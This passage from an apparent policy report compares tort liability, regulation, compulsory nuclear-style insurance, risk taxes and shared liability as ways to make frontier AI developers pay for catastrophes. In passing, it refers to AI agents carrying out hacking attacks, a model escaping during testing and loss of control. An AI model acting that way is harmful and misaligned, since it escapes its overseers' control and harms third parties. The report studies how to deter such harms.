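Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose one. They think tort law should fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation of frontier AI, and should then support that regulation. Besides the difficulties of proof and payment, they argue that harms such as election interference may injure no one in a way a court can compensate. Tort cases can take years and most settle, so courts produce few rulings to guide companies. Judges and juries may not understand the technology, and many experts who could explain it have close ties to the developers.

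Like Shulman and Thornley, they also worry about developers that underestimate the danger. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter a company that does not expect an accident, but a regulator can still make it take precautions.

Even so, they see advantages in tort law that would remain after the gap is filled. Courts can judge a new practice without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and lobbyists would find it harder to win over judges in fifty states than one regulator. Companies may also go beyond the regulations if they know that compliance will not fully protect them in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues are therefore wary of laws that make compliance a complete defence.

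Weil replies that legislation could deal with the slowness of the courts. Companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, and a statute could create that expectation before the first case. He would require companies to carry insurance, so that those that underestimate their risks also have to satisfy a more cautious insurer. He adds that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices, but that frontier AI doesn't have enough of them, and that no list of rules short of a ban would make an arbitrarily capable model safe.

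Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could discourage AI development that would do more good than harm, because developers would pay for the harm without being paid for all of the good. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, because excusing companies from paying for their accidents gives the largest subsidy to whoever creates the most risk.

His reply to the objection that juries cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe is less convincing. He says that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, without evidence from an accident. But regulators can often use a rougher estimate. To decide whether to require a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk, a regulator needs to know only whether the expected harm is above or below $400 million a year. A jury calculating punitive damages needs the figure itself. If it thinks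 the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, the award in the illustration will be $100 billion instead of $10 billion.

The two sides disagree less than the word "centerpiece" suggests. Both want legislatures to rewrite the liability rules, and Weil wants regulation for some of what tort law cannot reach. For example, a company that publishes a powerful model might help foreign rivals catch up, and so push an American competitor into releasing something unsafe. No court would make the first company pay for that. American judgments may also be unenforceable abroad, and private developers may be unable to keep foreign governments from stealing their models, however much liability they face.

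### The first lawsuits

In the most important early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could count as a product because Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

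Garcia's son used the chatbot, but most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. A lawsuit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is closer to that situation. The plaintiff alleges that Grok altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at other people's request, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). She has sued only xAI, not the users, on claims that include negligence and defective design. The court may therefore have to decide how far a developer is responsible when someone else chose to do the harm.

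The hacking incidents of 2026 led to a different kind of case. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports four developments from one week at the turn of October, none of them a claim for damages by an injured person. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's unfair competition law. News broke of a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and California's attorney general announced a subpoena. Private plaintiffs under the California law can obtain court orders and the return of money, but not damages, so the nonprofit's case cannot show what a developer would have to pay for an accident.

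Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, is optimistic about existing law. In *Slippery slop*, she points out that several judges have already let suits against AI companies go forward. But surviving a motion to dismiss shows only that the plaintiff would have a valid claim if all the allegations were true, and the difficulties of proving them come later.

Developers can also try to pass the cost on to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Terms like these cannot stop an injured stranger from suing the developer. But if customers must reimburse the developer for what it pays, the cost falls on companies that cannot retrain the model, and the developer has less reason to make it safer.

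### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI companies liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. He and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would. But Weil argued again in October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), that existing law needs to change.

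Several members of Congress have proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling the argument over whether software counts as one. Victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would go further. A victim of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). This would remove one of the main obstacles to suing over injuries from a technology that nobody knows how to make safe.

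Two proposals from October 2026 deal specifically with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The bill would fill the gap in the hacking law, but a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

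On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft, which Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by their agents, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It is therefore closer to Weil's strict liability than the Hawley-Murphy bill is.

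The prospects for such bills improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the party is preparing legislation on company liability. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Other legislators want to narrow developers' liability in return for safety measures.

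### The European Union

The EU has extended strict product liability to AI. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. She need not have bought or used the product.

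The directive also eases two problems an American plaintiff would face. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company also cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that someone else's act, such as a crime, contributed to the damage alongside the defect.

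But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Hugging Face, a company, could not have used the directive to sue OpenAI. In most cases, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for a failure that no researcher had foreseen. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, the directive does not let member states cap a producer's total liability. But it does not provide for punitive damages or require companies to carry insurance.

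In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who needed to prove fault, including businesses. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused what its AI system did, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

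## The case for compulsory insurance: the nuclear model

Governments can require companies that could not pay for a disaster to buy insurance in advance. American law has required this of nuclear power plants since 1957. Trout thinks it should require something similar of frontier AI developers, mainly because he expects the right kind of insurer to make them safer. He works for one of several AI insurance start-ups, but he finished the research before joining.

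### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money whenever it can prevent an accident for less than the claim would cost. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick and improved the firefighters' equipment. After the Second World War, car insurers paid for crashworthiness ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

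An insurer may pay for precautions that none of its customers would buy alone. A company that insures a whole street gains when one homeowner's fireproofing protects the neighbours, just as a single insurer covering both of Kunreuther and Heal's airlines would gain when one airline's precautions protect the other.

The insurer's most obvious tool is to lower the premium when it can see that a customer is careful. Some car insurers offer drivers the chance of a discount if they install a device that records how they drive. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept the offer, and those who accepted then became 30 per cent safer.

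Insurers have other tools when they cannot judge the risk precisely. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, or refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. A deductible, the first part of each loss that the customer pays, leaves the customer some reason to be careful. Insurers also advise their customers, write safety codes and fund research. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new dangers of electricity.

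But a liability insurer pays only for successful claims, so it saves as much by defeating a claim as by preventing the injury. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and it is one reason he prefers strict liability. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, so the insurer gains much less by hiding evidence of it.

### When this outweighs moral hazard

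Trout's test is whether the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents more than make up for the moral hazard that its cover creates.

Suppose a company ought to spend $100 million a year on safety but spends only $40 million, because it could not pay for a disaster and is racing its competitors. Once insured, it takes less care and would spend only $30 million if the insurer left it alone. If the insurer's inspections and conditions raise spending to $70 million, insurance has made the company safer. If they raise it to only $35 million, the public would have been better off without the insurance. If the company had already been spending $100 million, the insurer would have had no shortfall to correct.

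Trout therefore looks first at how badly a company's incentives are distorted, and then at whether an insurer is likely to correct them. He finds plenty of room for improvement in the incentives of frontier developers, because their ability to pay is limited, their founders are optimistic, and the whole industry shares a reputation. An AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would hurt every developer, but each would rather leave the cost of preventing it to the others.

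An insurer is more likely to act on this when the risk is large. It can learn about small accidents by paying claims and adjusting its prices, but a disaster might bankrupt it, so it has to study that danger in advance. Inspection is also cheaper per dollar of cover when the insurer has a few large customers instead of thousands of small ones. People in the industry say insurers give disproportionate attention to policies worth more than about $100 million.

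How well insurance prevents accidents also depends on the kind of insurer. Trout finds that most of the success stories involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. These owners benefit directly if the mutual prevents accidents, and they know their industry well enough to notice when a fellow member is neglecting safety. Competition between ordinary insurers can weaken prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium.

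A single insurer for the whole industry avoids that problem but may create another under negligence law. Courts often judge a company's care by what the rest of the industry does, so the insurer could keep claims down by keeping every company's standards low. Strict liability would prevent this.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started and make sure there would be money for victims. The Act combines compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry can owe.

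The plant's private policy pays first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, with figures for July 2025, puts this cover at $500 million per site. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. These "retrospective premiums" are due only after an accident and are limited to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme has 95 reactors, 94 of them operating, so this layer can raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, a surcharge of up to 5 per cent adds about $7.9 million per reactor. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. Above that, the Act commits Congress only to decide whether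 further relief is needed, and names no source of funding.

The Act also channels liability, which means claims for a nuclear accident end up with the reactor's owner even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. The supplier does not need separate cover, and insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy. But the supplier also has less to lose from selling a bad valve. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near the plant could not claim on its home insurance.

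Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which brings the rule close to strict liability. The law is less clear for lesser releases. Sisters exposed to radioactive material stored at a site in Missouri sued its owner under the Act, and the courts had to decide whether a company that obeyed federal safety rules could still be liable under state law. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in May 2026. One federal appeals court allows such claims and three others do not. An AI law modelled on the Act would avoid years of similar argument if it stated whether compliance is a defence.

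### A $30 billion accident

Suppose that one reactor has a severe accident that does $30 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| All 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| All 95 reactors, at $7.9 million each in surcharges | about $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | about $13.7 billion |

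The victims would also have to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that an owner pays at most $24.7 million a year in retrospective premiums for each reactor, so collecting the second layer would take more than six years. Once payments passed 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first.

The owner of the damaged reactor would pay about $166 million in retrospective premiums and surcharges, the same as the owner of every other reactor and less than 1 per cent of the damage. The prospect of losing a valuable plant already gives the owner a reason to prevent an accident, and the second layer adds little to it. The second layer has a more useful effect on other owners. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion because of a mistake at a plant it does not own, so it has a strong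 interest in how other companies run their plants.

No American accident has come close to testing this. The most expensive, Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

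The Fukushima accident in 2011 was much worse. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation, and the American scheme can collect retrospective premiums for each one, so it would provide up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident, about half of what would be needed.

### What the cap is worth

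Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims money they might not get through ordinary lawsuits. Congress renewed the scheme again in 2024, extending it by 40 years to the end of 2065.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at roughly $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000.

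The cap's value to the industry depends on the assumed odds of an accident. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, the cap would save the industry nearly $84 billion in such an accident, so it is worth about $840,000 a year per reactor. At odds of 1 in 10,000, it is worth ten times as much. Even without the cap, though, the owner would probably go bankrupt and leave most of the bill unpaid. The Act makes far more money available than most owners could raise alone, so victims of a large accident may be better off with the cap and the pool than with neither.

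### Did insurers make nuclear power safer?

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants it considers riskier. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings broadly agree with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90 per cent, and he credits insurers with much of the decline.

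The premiums probably had little to do with it. A surcharge of 20 per cent on a $1.1 million premium would cost $220,000 a year, which is trivial for a nuclear plant. Pressure from other owners looks more important. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company's managers ignored warnings and the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

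The Commission was also inspecting the plants during this time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the insurers. Private insurers have also stayed cautious. The $500 million they offer is not much more than their 1957 maximum after inflation, and it is only about 3 per cent of what the scheme can pay. Most of the rest would come from reactor owners, who have promised to help pay for accidents at one another's plants.

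### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear rules to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, how the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer's liability for them would be strict, exclusive and limited.

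Under exclusive liability, only the developer would have to pay for harm, not the business using its model. This would simplify lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their cover, as channelling does for reactors. But a bank that gave an AI agent far too much access to its systems would owe nothing to strangers harmed as a result. Trout answers that users can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous and developers come to know far more about them than users do.

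The cap is there mainly to keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would just make them do less. Someone who thinks developers are already building too much, too fast would see that as an advantage.

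Like Weil, Trout also expects compulsory insurance to restrain developers that underestimate the danger.

Trout's later paper sets out what the insurance mandate should look like, and contrasts it with one that he thinks would do little good.

| | The mandate Trout proposes | The mandate he warns against |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | The few developers at the frontier | Many developers and businesses using AI |
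| Harms covered | Named catastrophes | A wide range, including many small accidents |
| Amount of cover | About $2 billion or more | About $100 million |
| Exclusions | None for the named catastrophes | Many |
| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Barred | Allowed |

Several insurers would probably compete to sell the broad, shallow cover. They would offer low prices to win customers and collect data, then wait to see what claims came in. With so many policyholders, they could not afford to examine each one closely. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them, which are the risks developers have the least reason to prevent.

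The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, instead of buying from these insurers. Google and Microsoft already do this for other risks. A captive's money belongs to the same group as the company it insures, and the captive is unlikely to tell its parent to delay a product. Smaller developers could not do the same and would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged.

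The narrow, deep mandate has the opposite problem, which is that insurers may be unwilling to sell the cover. Insurers told Trout they might provide a few hundred million dollars of it, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. In his 2026 article, he adds that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for lawsuits over much smaller harms.

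Trout's solution is for the developers to form a mutual and insure one another. It would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess the risks. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, as the members of American Nuclear Insurers do, though Trout expects this to cost developers more and lead to less spending on prevention. He thinks the threat would encourage developers to choose the mutual. Antitrust law should not be a serious obstacle, because Congress has exempted insurers from much of it, but the mutual could not shut out a competitor without good reason.

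The idea has gained some support in the insurance industry. People from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), though not all of them endorse every claim in it. The report predicts that insurers will be able to offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate. It says the worst risks, such as a loss of control, will require new institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers.

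### Would $2 billion be enough?

The amount of cover looks too small to solve the problem of companies that can't pay. The firm in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. It could already lose its own $50 billion, which is 25 times what a $2 billion policy would pay. An insurer covering only its expected loss would charge $2 million a year. The $200 million safeguard that halves the risk would reduce this premium by only $1 million.

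Even at 10 per cent of the insured amount, the entire premium would be only $200 million, so a discount alone could not make the safeguard worth buying. The insurer could still require the safeguard as a condition of cover, but it too would have only $2 billion at stake, so it would have little reason to demand such an expensive precaution. Cover of $200 billion, the figure in Trout's 2024 paper, would create a substantial incentive, because the safeguard would then save $100 million a year in premiums. No private insurer would offer anything close to that much, which is why Trout also wants the government to cover losses that insurers cannot.

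A $2 billion mandate could still do some good by creating an organisation whose only job is to study AI catastrophes. It might notice dangers that developers had overlooked, and require precautions that cost millions instead of hundreds of millions.

A mutual for AI developers would also have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. If five developers had to raise the same $15 billion as the reactor owners, each would owe $3 billion instead of $158 million. If the disaster bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would owe even more. They would have a strong reason to inspect one another, but they are direct competitors and might not want a rival's engineers examining their unreleased models. Nuclear plant owners had far fewer secrets to protect from one another when they set up their system, because most were electricity companies with local monopolies.

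### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think AI insurance is more likely to resemble cyber insurance than nuclear insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers are unlikely to set prices that reward AI companies for reducing risk.

Cyber insurers have had decades to learn how to do this. For much of that time they relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. According to Trout's account of the evidence, premiums have depended heavily on easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might save little or nothing. Technology and attackers' methods also changed so fast that insurers struggled to tell which precautions worked. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan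 Cunningham found in 2021 that insurers' growing use of data had changed how they advertised and priced their policies, but that its effect on their behaviour was "largely symbolic".

After an attack, some cyber insurers have made matters worse by supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company. This avoids creating evidence of negligence for a lawsuit, but it also keeps the company from learning how the attackers got in. Losing such information could be especially harmful for AI, because so much about its dangers is still unknown.

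Trout accepts much of this but thinks cyber insurers have begun to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He suggests AI insurers could likewise refuse to cover companies without basic safeguards, and could test models by trying to make them misbehave, which is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant. Even with these tests, though, an insurer would not know what controls to require for a very capable model. Engineers know that a second login check keeps out many intruders, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to keep such a model under control.

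He also argues that crude prices are better than none, because premiums that rise with the scale of a company's operations will at least discourage it from expanding recklessly. But such premiums would hardly reflect the risk of a model escaping during testing, when it may have no customers or sales yet.

Trout would address the problem of the lawyers by changing the law. After states required companies to disclose data breaches, insurers and their customers had less to gain from hiding them and put more effort into limiting the harm. Trout expects California's new transparency law for frontier developers to help in the same way, and strict liability to help more. Unlike most cyber insurance, his proposal would also have a specialised insurer with a handful of very large customers. Schwarcz himself accepted, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, that specialised insurers can be good at reducing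 losses. The cyber evidence is therefore strongest against the broad, shallow mandate that Trout also opposes.

Another worry is that a government that leaves safety to insurers may never develop its own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, and points out that car insurers helped to make airbags compulsory. Nuclear insurers have always worked alongside an agency that can shut a plant down, but American AI developers don't need a licence from any agency to train or release a frontier model. An insurance mandate would need a regulator that could at least stop a developer whose policy had been cancelled. Otherwise the developer could ignore the insurer's conditions and carry on without cover.

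## Charging for losses that no company could pay

If the $50 billion firm in the earlier example caused a $1 trillion loss, all its assets and a $2 billion insurance policy would still leave $948 billion unpaid. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to charge the firm for that part of the risk in advance, or to make other companies liable for it. The proposals differ mainly in who works out the price.

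### Strict liability with a tax on top

After the BP spill, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) proposed a two-tier liability system for deepwater drilling in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*. The first tier would make the company operating a well strictly liable for all the losses a spill directly causes, abolishing the $75 million cap that American law at the time placed on most such liability. Victims would claim only from the operator, which could sign agreements requiring its contractors to reimburse it. Courts would not have to divide the blame among several companies, and the operator would have a strong reason to supervise its contractors.

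Viscusi and Zeckhauser would require an operator to prove, before drilling, that it could pay for a very large spill out of its own assets, its insurance and its contractors' promises. For the Gulf of Mexico they suggest $20 billion, the size of the compensation fund BP set up. The rules at the time usually required $10 million to $35 million. Too low a figure would attract small companies with little to lose, but raising it too far would shut out companies that might drill most efficiently.

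The second tier is a risk tax on the expected losses above the amount the company has shown it can pay. If the firm in the example were uninsured, it would spend $200 million on the safeguard to cut its tax from $950 million a year to $475 million.

The government would put the money in a fund for victims whose losses exceeded a company's resources. But at $950 million a year, ignoring interest, the fund would take a thousand years to cover one such disaster. The tax is therefore more useful for preventing a catastrophe than for compensating victims.

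Viscusi and Zeckhauser would also abolish punitive damages for oil spills, because a large spill is certain to be noticed and traced to its source. This reasoning is weaker for AI misuse, which can be hard to trace to one developer.

### Setting the tax by auction

To set the tax, the government would have to estimate how likely losses of each size are, including losses larger than any so far. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that it could do this well, so they suggest asking companies that know the business to bid. Insurers or other oil companies would each name a price for taking on a small share, say 5 per cent, of any damage above what the operator could pay, and the lowest bid would win.

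Suppose the lowest bid to cover 5 per cent of the excess is $10 million. At that price, covering the whole excess would cost $200 million, so the operator would pay $10 million to the winning bidder and $190 million in tax for the 95 per cent that the government carries. If the operator then made the well safer, the next round of bids should be lower, and every $1 million off the winning bid would save the operator $20 million.

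The method works only if the bidders could pay, and they can be judgment-proof too. In the running example, 5 per cent of the excess loss is $47.5 billion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $47.5 million a year. But a bidder worth $5 billion could lose no more than $5 billion, so it might take on the share for only $5 million a year. The firm would then pay $100 million in total instead of $950 million, and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

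The government could make bidders prove they had the money, but very few companies could set aside $47.5 billion, and perhaps none would bid. It could instead auction a much smaller share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would expose the bidder to only $950 million. But the government would then have to multiply the bid by 1,000, which would also multiply any error in it.

Even bidders with enough money might get the price wrong. The lowest bid tends to come from whoever thinks the danger is smallest, so it may be too low. But bidders usually want extra payment for taking on a risk they do not understand, which would push the tax above the expected loss, and there is no reason to think these two errors would cancel out.

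For frontier AI, the best-informed bidders would be the other developers, and there are only a few of them. They might agree to bid low for one another to reduce everyone's tax, and the government would struggle to distinguish this from honest optimism. Bidders, like insurers, would also charge nothing for the risk of human extinction.

### The government as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers. Experts would estimate the risk. Developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

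A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Experts would estimate the chance of each in a regular survey, perhaps once a year. The developers would take part because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but most respondents would be independent.

It is difficult to pay experts for accuracy when the event they forecast may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

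Suppose the experts are asked whether a certain disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. On average they predict that 20 per cent of them will say yes, but 30 per cent do, so those who said yes earn a bonus. An expert who believes the answer is yes will treat her own opinion as some evidence that others share it. She will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so she can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This works only if she thinks most of the others will answer honestly too.

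Developers have a reason to lie, because lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own estimates. Those estimates would then affect only its rivals' fees, which it would have no wish to reduce. Developers would still all gain by agreeing to give low estimates, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

The Truth Serum rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. Trout also acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

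Unlike a bidder or a private insurer, the government could charge for losses that nobody could compensate, including extinction. Trout notes that governments could not pay for such a disaster either, so for that part of the risk the fee is really a tax. The experts' estimates would not depend on whether anyone expected to pay a claim.

It is less clear that the fee would reward a careful developer. Trout criticises the fees the US government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an owner could reduce the fee only by choosing a smaller plant. Trout's sample survey question has a similar weakness, because respondents would estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on answers to questions like this, two developers that used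 the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee, however different their precautions. To reward precautions, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which most independent experts would know little about.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry. But money spent on research could not go to victims, so the government would have to pay large claims out of general taxation.

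### The terrorism backstop

The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism insurance. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism from commercial policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer the cover again and committed the government to sharing the largest losses.

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The government pays nothing unless certified acts of terrorism cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the scheme. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses. If an insurer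 had collected $1 billion in those premiums and lost $1.2 billion in an attack, it would pay a $200 million deductible and $200 million of the remaining $1 billion, and the government would pay $800 million. The scheme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

The government charges no premium in advance for this promise, though it can recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Insurers earned about $64 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025. Viscusi and Zeckhauser object that subsidised cover encourages people to build in places that terrorists are likely to attack.

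A free backstop would do more harm for AI than for terrorism. The owner of an office tower can do little to prevent terrorism, so undercharging him does limited damage. A frontier developer has far more control over whether its model causes a disaster, and a free backstop would be worth the most to the most dangerous developer.

Free cover is also politically popular. The federal terrorism insurance scheme has few opponents because it has cost taxpayers nothing for more than twenty years. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034, and the bill's sponsor noted that there had never been a claim (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own version in September by unanimous consent (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

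Even if the government charges for the promise, it may charge too little. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that insures company pensions, collects far less than the risk it takes on is worth. They blame a failure to allow for fat tails. Lobbying could make the problem worse for AI, because a few developers would know exactly what a higher fee cost them, while millions of taxpayers would hardly notice a fee that was too low.

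### Making the rest of the industry pay

Under shared residual liability, when one frontier developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the others must pay the rest. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) models this on the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers by charging the surviving insurers. The Price-Anderson Act already makes reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents equally, but Friedman would charge riskier developers more.

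Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. Its rivals would owe the $150 billion it could not pay, so together they face an expected cost of $150 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save them $75 million a year and save the developer $25 million. If the precaution cost $60 million a year, the developer would not buy it alone, but the rivals would gain by paying for it or pressing the developer to adopt it.

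Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards and outside audits. They might also form mutual insurers that offer more cover to members with better safeguards. An advantage over a risk tax is that no official would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, because each developer would have its own money at stake and could make its own estimate. However, developers that underestimate the danger would do too little monitoring.

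Monitoring is useful only if the developers can stop a careless rival. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, airlines could refuse bags from a carrier that did not screen them, but AI developers have no comparable power over one another. Each developer would also prefer that the others spend the time and money on monitoring. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but established companies could abuse the exemption to keep out a new competitor.

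Careful developers could also pay for careless ones. Friedman would estimate each developer's riskiness with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how big the developer is. A large company with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one, and better testing would not reduce its share. A formula that rewarded better testing would need reliable evidence about each developer's precautions.

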